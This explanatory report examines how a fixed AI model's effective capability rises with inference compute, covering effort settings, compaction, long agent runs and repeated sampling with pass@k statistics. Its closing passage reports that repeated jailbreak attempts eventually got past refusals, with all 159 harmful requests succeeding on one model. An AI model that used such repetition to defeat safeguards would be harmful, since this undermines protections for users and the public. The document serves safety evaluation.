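# How a released AI model's effective capability grows as users spend more inference compute

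## What inference compute is, and the assumption that release fixes capability

Inference compute is the computation a finished AI model uses when someone runs it. Training compute is the computation used once to make the model. Until late 2024, most people who tested language models or wrote rules for them concentrated on training, because it seemed to determine what a model could do. Users have since learned to get noticeably better results from an unchanged model by using more inference compute on each task. This matters for safety as well as business, because developers decide how to release a model partly based on tests they run beforehand, with whatever amount of inference compute the testers chose.

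### Weights, tokens and release

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

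Everything after that is inference: the model answers users' requests, and its weights don't change. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It writes them one at a time, and each requires another pass through the network. An answer twice as long takes roughly twice as much compute, so tokens (or the dollars a provider charges for them) are a convenient unit for inference compute. A "reasoning" model uses far more tokens than a plain chatbot because it first writes out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that can be thousands of tokens long.

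A developer releases a model by publishing its weights for download or by keeping them on its own servers and selling access. Most people use models through systems built around them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Software that gives a model tools and memory, or lets it plan and act over many steps, is called a scaffold.

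Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They set a risk threshold in advance, a level of dangerous capability at which they must add safeguards or hold the model back, and then check whether the new model reaches it. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document for the model o1, is an early example. It grades four kinds of risk from low to critical, and OpenAI's rules allowed the company to deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these tests led several developers to release new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because the developers could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

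### Why one test seemed enough

A rule of this kind makes sense only if the test result stays true after release. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the premise that would guarantee this, which is that a model's capabilities depend primarily on the compute and data used to train it. If so, capability is a property of the weights, and testing them once is enough to describe the model for good.

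This assumption was reasonable. Researchers had found regular mathematical relations, known as scaling laws, between training compute and performance, and extra inference compute improved performance little by comparison. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results for GPT-4o, the company's main model in mid-2024, on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. A single answer from GPT-4o was right 9.3% of the time. Drawing 64 answers and keeping the most common one took 64 times the compute and raised that to 13.4%.

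*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Toby Ord, Forethought, 2025) observes that many other techniques hit plateaus that no amount of further inference could exceed. Someone running a GPT-4-class model with 100,000 times the usual compute might have had no good use for most of it, so a tester who stopped at a modest budget was not missing much. The assumption that release fixes capability was also convenient for lawmakers, who could, for example, impose duties on any model above a certain amount of training compute without considering how people would run it.

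### What o1 changed

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, having trained the model with reinforcement learning to produce long, productive chains of thought. The announcement included two charts showing that accuracy on the AIME rose with the compute spent on reinforcement learning and with the compute spent at the time of use. Both charts had logarithmic horizontal axes, so each further step up in accuracy required multiplying the compute.

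OpenAI also published scores for three models on the 2024 exam, with one answer per problem and with a majority vote over 64:

| Model | One answer | Vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Voting raised o1-preview's score by twelve percentage points, three times GPT-4o's gain. It raised o1's score by nine points, but o1 had less room to improve, and voting removed about a third of its remaining errors. When OpenAI drew 1,000 answers per problem and used a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%. The scoring function is a trained component, so this last gain did not come from o1's weights alone. The exam has only fifteen problems, and the full increase from 74% to 93% amounts to fewer than three of them.

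OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the gold-medal line. No human contestant gets that many submissions, but a user who can check a program automatically can try as many versions as their budget allows.

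Training still matters. o1 gained from extra inference because of how OpenAI had trained it. Goemans and colleagues similarly explain that reasoning models did not appear earlier because scaling up inference on older models was not very effective, and reinforcement learning changed that. Training therefore determines how a model's success varies with inference compute, and the user's spending determines where on that curve the model operates. Forethought roughly estimated that one order of magnitude more inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, so 10,000 times the inference would be worth some 600 times the pre-training. Ord warned against relying on such formulas because the benefit varies greatly between tasks, but even a much lower rate would mean that training alone does not fix capability.

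### A definition of effective capability

It helps to have a precise quantity to argue about. Fix a task, or a set of tasks. Let *w* be the model's weights, *B* a budget and *t* a date. Effective capability, *E(w, B, t)*, is the highest success probability over all methods known at time *t* that cost at most *B*. In symbols:

*E(w, B, t) = max { p(w, m) : m ∈ M(t), c(m) ≤ B }*

where *M(t)* is the set of methods known at time *t*, *c(m)* is what method *m* costs, and *p(w, m)* is how often it succeeds with the weights *w*. A method is a complete recipe: how long the model runs, how many attempts it makes, which tools it has, how somebody or something picks the final answer. All of that counts towards the cost. The recipe must leave the weights alone, and it must rely on them to do the solving, since otherwise one could "improve" a feeble model by forwarding the question to a better one.

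The closest published measure to *E* is in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which measures a model's expected success under a stated procedure, set of tasks, software environment and budget. The paper states that the result estimates performance in that configuration "rather than an intrinsic property of the model". Its measure describes one procedure at a time, whereas *E* is the best that anyone could do by choosing among procedures.

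*E* cannot fall when the budget rises from *B* to *B′*. Every method that costs at most *B* also costs at most *B′*, so a user can still pick whichever was best before and leave the rest of the money unspent. *E* also cannot fall over time if methods stay known once they are discovered, because *M(t)* then only gains members.

This is close to a tautology, and it doesn't establish how much *E* rises. The curve could be flat. The argument also depends on users keeping the same access to the model. If a provider withdraws a setting or adds a filter, users lose methods, which can lower the capability they can reach. If *B* is measured in dollars, a fall in token prices also raises capability per dollar, because the same budget buys more tokens, even if the weights and methods stay the same.

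The curve for a single method, however, can go down. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) made two small open models reason for longer than they otherwise would by appending the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to conclude. On sixty AIME problems, the better of the two, DeepSeek-R1-32B, rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to a peak of 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000, a loss of about half a problem. The drop on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, is more convincing. The model's score fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a loss of about five questions. In many of the cases that Zhou and colleagues read by hand, the model had found the right answer and then abandoned it. But a user with a budget of 16,000 tokens can stop at 10,000, so *E* on GPQA Diamond at the larger budget is at least 55.6%.

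Yang and colleagues found a larger reversal. On programming problems, they had each of five inexpensive models write three programs and then judge which was best, under a spending cap four times that of a single attempt. The average score was 8.6 percentage points below that of the single attempt, because the judging stage sometimes returned no usable choice and the attempt was then counted as a failure. Submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points, at the same cost.

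### What a pre-release test measures

A test run before release uses one method, *m₀*, chosen by the testers, at one budget, *B₀*, on one date, *t₀*. For any later date and any budget at least as large, the definition gives:

*p(w, m₀) ≤ E(w, B₀, t₀) ≤ E(w, B, t)*

Unless sampling luck raised it, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability. No experiment can establish an upper bound, because a method nobody has tried might always score higher.

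The *o1 system card* gives an example of capability measured at a specific inference budget. To assess hacking ability, OpenAI gave o1 twelve attempts at each practice exercise, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. The model solved 46% of the high-school exercises and 13% of the professional ones, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk low. That rating applied to the model in general, although the percentages applied only to twelve attempts of up to 60 rounds each. OpenAI acknowledged this, describing its evaluations as a lower bound because longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more capability.

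Testers can also fall short of the best performance possible on the day of the test, which is the gap on the left of the inequality. Elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do, is hard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for catastrophic risk, tested an early version of o1 on multi-step computer tasks. With a basic scaffold, it seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, including by letting the model select among six options at each step. With this scaffold, o1 did better than the best public model had with the basic one, and about as well as people given two hours per task. The comparison is a little uneven because the public model was not tested with the adapted scaffold. METR still did not treat the new score as a good upper bound, estimating that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, such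 as the model misusing its tools.

The gap on the right opens later, as users spend larger compute budgets and use newer methods. For this reason, *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends reporting capability as a curve over compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the usual practice of giving a model one modest budget and one chance to submit often understates what it can do. The paper compares this practice to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.

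### More spending, better methods, new weights

An AI product can be more capable a year after launch for three reasons. Users may spend more on running the same weights, which raises *B*. They may find better ways to run those weights, which changes *t*. Or the developer may ship new weights, perhaps under a similar name, which changes *w* and means there is a new model to test. Only gains from the first two count as growth in a released model's effective capability.

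In practice the three get mixed up. o1-preview's AIME score rose from 44.6% to 56.7% solely because more answers were sampled from the same weights, while the move from o1-preview to o1 also involved new weights. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 mixes training and inference, because even a single answer from o1 includes a long chain of thought, and OpenAI generally ran o1 at its maximum compute setting. A headline that an AI "improved" from 9% to 83% on the AIME would combine all these effects.

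Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from the base model, and divide them by source. Inference gain comes from using more compute when the model is run. Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, or several copies working together. Their example is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Asset gain comes from something the developer and its testers never had, such as classified data or a government's weapons expertise.

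The rest of this report covers inference gain, along with systems gain where it consumes compute, as most scaffolds do. These categories don't fit *E* exactly, because Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as a systems gain. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it falls outside *E(w, B, t)* for the original *w*. Asset gain is separate, since it is available only to the few who hold the asset. Inference and systems gains also overlap heavily. For example, a hacking agent needs a scaffold to know where to look and a large budget to try many attacks, and it can be hard to tell whether the scaffold or the budget was responsible for finding a vulnerability.

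Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the base model may still limit what spending and scaffolding can achieve, which is an objection to giving any of this much weight. Many of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. The AIME scores also suggest a limit, since o1-preview got 56.7% with 64 answers while o1 got 74.4% with one. They reply that dangerous results come within reach of more people as accessible models improve, even if the best models still set the ceiling. That seems right, and even if the base model does impose a limit, a single test is not enough, because a model that tested a little below a risk threshold needs only a modest gain to cross it.

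## High-effort modes and longer single runs

The simplest way to spend more inference compute on a released model is to let a single run last longer. A user can choose a setting that makes the model reason more before it answers, or can give the model tools and a large token budget and let it work for hours or days. The weights stay the same in both cases.

### How extra tokens raise the success rate

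Every token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so written reasoning works like scratch paper. A model that has to give the product of two long numbers immediately gets only a few passes through the network before it must answer. If it writes out its steps, it can use hundreds of passes, store partial results and recheck a line that looks wrong. OpenAI says the reasoning behind one response can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

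Reasoning can't supply facts that the model doesn't have, such as whether a program it has just written runs. To get such facts, a scaffold puts the model in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model uses the output to choose its next command. The loop ends when the model submits its work or the budget runs out.

Correcting mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the model gets each step right 98% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. With no checking, the chance of success is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Now suppose the model catches 90% of its mistakes and redoes the step each time. Each step then ends correctly with probability 0.98 / (1 − 0.02 × 0.9), or about 99.8%, and the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time. The redone steps add only about 2% to the work,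 though the checks also use tokens.

This calculation is optimistic because some real mistakes are irreversible, and a model may make the same mistake again on the second try. It also depends on the model being able to find its errors, which fits AISI's observation that extra compute helps most where an agent can run code or test an exploit, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

### Compaction

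A long loop eventually reaches the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, the length of several long novels. An agent that reads files and test results all day can fill it.

Cost becomes a problem even earlier, because each new call to the model normally includes the whole history so far. If an agent makes 1,000 calls and adds 2,000 tokens to the history each time, the history reaches two million tokens, which is too long for the window. Even if it fitted, the calls together would read about a billion tokens, nearly all of them text the model had read before. A "billion-token run" can therefore involve far less than a billion tokens of new text. Providers can cache repeated input and bill it at a separate rate, but the total number of tokens read still grows with the square of the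 number of steps.

Compaction deals with both problems by shortening the history. When the history reaches a set length, the model summarizes the older part and the software replaces that part with the summary. The run then continues until the history fills up again. In the example above, compacting at 200,000 tokens would keep the total below about 200 million, not counting the tokens used to write the summaries.

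Developers now build compaction into their services. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a guide for programmers using Claude, describes summaries that the model writes on Anthropic's servers, with an option to keep the most recent exchanges word for word. OpenAI's version produces an encrypted item that people can't read, which carries forward the important state and reasoning. AISI's testing software, Inspect, also has compaction. AISI's *Compaction* lists 90% of the context window as the default trigger, and the software can warn the model beforehand to save important material to a separate memory.

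A summary can leave out something the model needs later, so Anthropic lets programmers write their own summarising instructions. After many rounds, the model is working from summaries of summaries. A programming agent is less affected by these omissions than most, because it can reread its code from disk. Anthropic finds that response quality degrades as a conversation grows, so compaction can improve the work even when there is room left in the window.

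Compaction adds methods to *M(t)*. If a model's developer never provided a summariser, a user can write one and get longer runs from the same weights.

### What an effort setting changes

Most users choose a reasoning effort rather than building loops or summarisers. This setting makes the same model do more or less work on a request. OpenAI has used up to seven levels: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. Each model supports only some of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest model in late 2026, doesn't support "none". Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels, from low to max, for its current Claude models. The default is high on most of them and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

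The effort setting affects how a model acts as well as how much it reasons before answering. At higher levels, Claude models may make more tool calls and set out a plan before acting. At low effort, they combine operations into fewer calls, and Haiku 5.5 becomes more likely to skip searches or checks, or to stop early, during long agent tasks. The setting therefore also affects how often the model corrects itself during an agent loop.

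Anthropic calls the effort level "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The model still decides how much to think about each request, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns that no level guarantees any thinking on a given request. Programmers set a hard limit on output separately. If a model reaches that limit while still reasoning, the user can pay for thousands of tokens and receive no answer, so OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

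Effort levels also aren't equivalent across models. Anthropic recalibrated them for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so "high" produces a different amount of thinking than it did on Sonnet 5. The company also reports that Claude Fable 5 at its lower settings often beats earlier models at xhigh. Readers therefore can't tell how much compute a test used if the report gives only the effort level.

Some developers sell a mode for hard problems above the ordinary effort levels. OpenAI's is called pro, and programmers can switch it on for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models and still choose an effort level within it. OpenAI bills all the tokens that go into the final answer at the model's normal rates, but its guide describes the mode only as doing "more model work", without specifying how much more or how the work is organised. OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models, tells customers that a typical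 request to GPT-6 Astra costs several times more in pro mode than in standard mode and takes much longer. Google has sold a comparable mode, Deep Think, whose release for Gemini 3 led to a dispute over safety testing.

OpenAI uses the same word for something different in ChatGPT. According to its billing rules, the Medium, High and Extra High settings for GPT-6 run GPT-6 Sol, while Pro runs GPT-6 Astra. Someone who moves from Medium to Extra High is using more compute on the same weights. Moving to Pro switches to a different model, so any improvement comes partly from new weights, even though Pro looks like the next effort setting.

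Developers vary in what they disclose about compute per request. OpenAI returns the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response, though not the reasoning itself. Anthropic gives a rough guide in advance, recommending xhigh for agent tasks that last over 30 minutes and have token budgets in the millions. Price is a less reliable measure of compute, because customers can pay more for speed without getting any extra thinking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists output at $40 per million tokens, or $80 in a fast mode that generates them up to two and a half times as quickly.

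### How far effort settings move scores

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) reports a large comparison of effort settings on a fixed set of questions. The benchmark has 820 problems that require little specialist knowledge but several kinds of reasoning at once. In one, a historian presents a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead contains a ZIP code, which the United States introduced only in 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. The researchers, who work at Meta, ran each of 11 models at several effort levels, with five attempts per problem, and used AI judges to award partial credit.

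They then treated every combination of model and effort level as a separate exam candidate and estimated its ability, *θ*, with a statistical model from educational testing. Leaving out a small correction for lenient or strict judges, the model is:

*ln( s / (1 − s) ) = a(θ − b) + noise*

Here *s* is the candidate's score on a problem (between 0 and 1), *b* is the problem's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the problem separates strong candidates from weak ones. The left-hand side is the logit of the score, so *θ* is also measured in logits. On a problem with *a* = 1, gaining one logit multiplies a candidate's odds, *s* / (1 − *s*), by *e*, about 2.7.

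From low to high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92 logits, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.88, GPT-5.4 Mini 0.74, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.65, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 0.62 each. GPT-5.4 Pro gained 0.012 from high to extra high, well within the margin of error. What these numbers mean for the score on a problem depends on where the model starts, as this conversion for *a* = 1 shows:

| Score before | After +0.012 | After +0.62 | After +0.92 |
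|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 17% | 22% |
| 50% | 50.3% | 65% | 72% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 94% | 96% |

A rise from 50% to 72% is substantial for a change of setting, and Patel and colleagues found the gains from low to high effort comparable to the differences between developers' models. The table is only a guide, though, because the gain varies by problem. On a problem with *a* = 0.5, the same 0.92 logits would raise a score of 50% only to 61%. The study also measured partial credit, so 72% isn't the chance of a perfect answer.

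The gains from higher effort also depended on the kind of problem. Going from low to medium effort helped most on spatial and intuitive problems, by 0.42 logits on average, but going from medium to high added only 0.12 or 0.13. The gain shrank less on logical reasoning problems, from 0.31 logits between low and medium to 0.26 between medium and high.

GPT-5.4 Pro may have gained so little because it is already a high-effort product and had most of the available benefit before anyone raised the setting. Anthropic's advice to customers is consistent with this. For Claude Fable 5.2, the company reports that most of the gain is already present at the high setting, that gains above it are uneven, and that max often adds little over xhigh. For the older Opus 4.7, it warns that max can cause overthinking on some tasks. Anthropic charges by the token, so its advice to use fewer tokens is more credible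 than a sales claim would be.

Very long reasoning can fail to return a complete answer, and the *θ* estimates leave out these failures. At extra-high effort, 2.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts came back empty or cut off because of technical failures. Patel and colleagues treated these attempts as missing data, and extra-high effort scored above high effort. If they had counted the attempts as wrong answers, extra-high effort would have scored slightly below high. Leaving them out is reasonable when estimating ability, but a user who gets an empty reply has to pay for another attempt.

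All of these runs were short. Each combination used about 56 million tokens for 4,100 attempts, or about 14,000 tokens each, and the model answered in a single turn. A plateau in these runs is weak evidence about an agent that has a token budget a thousand times larger and spends most of it acting and reading results.

### How tokens grow with the length of a task

AISI compared the number of tokens an agent needs for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person. For each of 211 software-engineering tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking exercises, it recorded the fewest tokens with which any observed agent had succeeded. The data cover 20 models for the software tasks and 11 for the hacking exercises. In both sets, tasks that take people longer needed more tokens, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Because the pattern appears even in the successful runs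 that used the fewest tokens, AISI suggests that it reflects a minimum amount of work each task requires, and not only wasted tokens.

AISI doesn't specify whether its exponent applies to human time or to tokens. Its chart plots tokens against human time, and the text describes compute as growing "in proportion to" that time, so the natural reading is that tokens grow as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. But AISI also illustrates the relation with rounded figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise much faster than that reading allows.

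| Relation | Growth in tokens, minute to hour | Growth in tokens, hour to 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens ∝ time^0.7 | 18 times | 13 times |
| Tokens ∝ time | 60 times | 40 times |
| Time ∝ tokens^0.7 | about 350 times | about 190 times |
| AISI's rounded figures | about 1,000 times | about 1,000 times |

Rounding doesn't explain the gap. Even if "thousands" meant 9,000 and "millions" meant one million, tokens would grow 111-fold while time grew 60-fold. Applying the exponent to tokens instead of time brings the numbers closer, but they still don't match.

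Another of AISI's results fits proportional growth better. "The Last Ones" is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. That budget is 1.5 million tokens per human hour, whereas a billion tokens for a 40-hour week would be 25 million per hour. This is only one exercise, but the exponent most likely applies to human time. The rounded figures are best treated as rough illustrations until AISI publishes the full analysis.

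The gain from a larger token budget depends on how token use scales with the time a human would need for the task. If tokens grow in proportion to human time, doubling the budget doubles the length of the longest task the model can complete. If tokens grow as human time to the power of 0.7, doubling the budget multiplies that length by 2.7. If human time instead grows as tokens to the power of 0.7, the factor is only 1.6.

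The fitted exponent may be too low because the data include only tasks that some agent solved. Long tasks that needed more tokens than the testers allowed are missing, and they would probably have made the line steeper. The minimum token count across many runs and models also reflects a lucky run by an efficient model, so a typical user should expect to need more tokens. AISI cautions that individual tasks vary widely around the trend, that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and that the minimum may change as models improve. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens. That improvement came with new weights, whereas the minimum for a model already released can fall only if users find methods that use fewer tokens.

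### MirrorCode

Software tasks that take people weeks can test very long runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR and launched it in June 2026. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, bioinformatics tools, cryptography software and interpreters for programming languages.

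The agent receives the program's documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run but not inspect. It can try any input and observe the output, write its own version, and score that version against the visible tests any number of times. It has no internet access, and compaction lets it continue past the context window. The new program counts as a solution only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test. An average of 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, which prevents it from passing by storing the answers in a table.

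MirrorCode allows agents a larger budget than most software benchmarks, which, according to Epoch AI, often limit spending to $1 to $10 per task. In the original experiments, agents could use a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, with no time limit. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an unaided engineer would need two to 17 weeks. If the agent spent money at an even rate, a $10 limit would have stopped it after about half an hour.

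The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one unusual case in a rarely used command. The benchmark's strict rule doesn't count this as solved, although Epoch AI reasonably regards the result as nearly perfect. Models typically passed at least 90% of the tests on programs they failed to rebuild, according to The Decoder's news report on the launch, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. The report gives success rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, and none rebuilt a large one. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, but apparently failed.

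These results show that a fixed model can make productive use of a budget hundreds of times larger than usual on some tasks. They don't show how capability grows with budget, because they compare different models, all with high budgets. The task also suits long runs unusually well because, unlike an engineer building something new, the agent can use the original program to settle any question about what the new one should do, and the tests to find its mistakes.

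Memorised code could also explain the scores, since the programs are mostly open source and models have probably seen them in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did. Recall therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the success, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out that it helped.

Epoch AI has since changed the set-up for its regularly updated leaderboard. It now leaves out the small programs and tests the remaining 15 in two programming languages each, with three attempts per task. It also raised the budget to ten billion tokens per attempt, so the new scores aren't comparable with those from the launch. A new seven-day limit would have stopped the 19-day run with nearly two-thirds of its working time left.

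## Repeated attempts and how the right one is chosen

A user can run the model on the same task many times instead of doing one very long run. The software running the model normally picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ, and a model that usually fails may occasionally succeed. The gain depends on how often the model succeeds and whether anyone can tell a successful attempt from the failed ones.

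### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Researchers call the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k:

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 50% after 69 attempts, 63% after 100, and over 99% after 500. For any small per-attempt success rate *p*, about 3/*p* attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

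The formula assumes that *p* stays the same from one attempt to the next. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this with a small Llama model that had attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce.

Testers don't know *p* and have to estimate pass@k from samples. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. They drew *n* samples per task, counted the *c* that succeeded, and worked out how often a random selection of *k* of those samples would include at least one success:

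*estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

Here *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, which is zero when *b* exceeds *a*. To score a whole benchmark, testers average the estimate over its tasks. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples and values of *k* up to 100.

Putting the measured success rate, *c*/*n*, into the first formula gives a biased answer. If *p* is 1% and testers draw 200 samples, this method gives an average of about 55% for pass@100, while the estimator averages the correct 63%. Even so, in about 13% of such tests none of the 200 samples succeeds, and the estimate is then zero for every *k*.

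Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample each, and 70.2% with 100. It solved one problem, decoding a scrambled string, in only 0.5% of attempts, which implies a 39% chance of solving it at least once in 100. Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, depends on the number of attempts. For one of their models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A tester who tunes a model for its best single answer may therefore choose a poor temperature for repeated attempts.

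### Why an average success rate misleads

Most benchmark reports give only the average success rate over all tasks. These three imaginary benchmarks have the same average but respond very differently to repeated attempts:

| Tasks in the benchmark | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass@500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have *p* = 1% | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| Half have *p* = 2%, half have *p* = 0 | 1% | 43% | 50% |
| One in 100 has *p* = 100%, the rest have *p* = 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

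The second benchmark can never exceed 50%, because no number of attempts solves a task with *p* = 0. Bay and Yearick prove that, in general, putting the average success rate into the formula overstates pass@k whenever tasks differ in difficulty and *k* is at least two. The easier tasks are solved early, so further attempts at them add little. To predict the results of repeated attempts, testers need the success rate on each task.

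### Large Language Monkeys

The best-known demonstration is by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, whose title refers to the monkeys that would eventually type Shakespeare by chance. They ran two Llama 3 models on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming, with 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, they made 250 attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and a scaffold for editing code. They also tested smaller and older models on two of the tasks. In every setting with Llama 3 or DeepSeek, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose smoothly. Some of the results for the other models were more extreme:

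| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| All eight Pythia models, competitive programming | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

At the time, the best system limited to a single attempt fixed 43% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs. Repeated attempts could also save money. With the same scaffold, DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the bugs with five attempts per bug, for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% with one attempt per bug, for $51.

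In the table, Gemma-2B's average chance of solving a programming problem in one attempt is 0.02%. If it had that chance on every problem, it would have solved about 86% of them with 10,000 attempts at each, instead of 7.1%. Its chance on most of the problems must have been far below that average, or zero.

Some of these successes may be luck. On the mathematics problems, an attempt counted as correct if its final answer matched, so a very weak model making 10,000 attempts will sometimes guess the answer when it is a small whole number. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to grade-school problems and found the reasoning sound in over 90%, but those solutions came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model than Pythia-160M. Luck is a less likely explanation for the software-bug result, since a random edit is unlikely to pass a test suite.

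Current models also gain from repetition. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., 2026) compares pass@1 with pass@5 on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks for agents. GPT-6 Astra gains 13.0 percentage points and Claude Fable 5.1 gains 20.9. But a better single-attempt score doesn't guarantee a better result from many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. The trained model then succeeds more often on average but can no longer reach some solutions that the original model reached occasionally.

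### Where the smooth curves come from

Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves roughly followed a power law. With constants *a* and *b* for each model and benchmark, the relation is:

*−ln(average pass@k) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ*

When few tasks remain unsolved, the left-hand side is close to the share of tasks unsolved. The law then means that each doubling of the number of attempts cuts that share by the same factor. This is puzzling because the formula for a single task predicts a much faster, exponential decline, in which every additional attempt cuts the chance of failure by a constant factor.

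Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the puzzle by the spread of difficulty across tasks. If success rates on a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ is 1/(*k* + 1), so 1% of tasks remain unsolved after 99 attempts and 0.1% after 999. This is a power law with *b* = 1, even though the failure rate on each task falls exponentially.

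The tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts are mostly those with a success rate per attempt below about 1/*k*. If the share of tasks with success rates below *x* is proportional to *x*ᵇ for small *x*, the share still unsolved is proportional to *k*⁻ᵇ. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this distribution of very hard tasks produces the power law and that, under mild conditions, no other distribution does. Progress is slow when *b* is small. For example, at *b* = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts.

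The explanation also accounts for an exception. Earlier researchers had made repeated attempts at jailbreaking, which means finding inputs that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. The success rate followed a power law for several leading models but rose faster for Llama 3 8B. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every one of the 159 harmful requests had worked on that model within the attempts allowed, so it had no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the curve. (Fitting the spread of success rates can also help predict the results of many attempts from fewer samples.)

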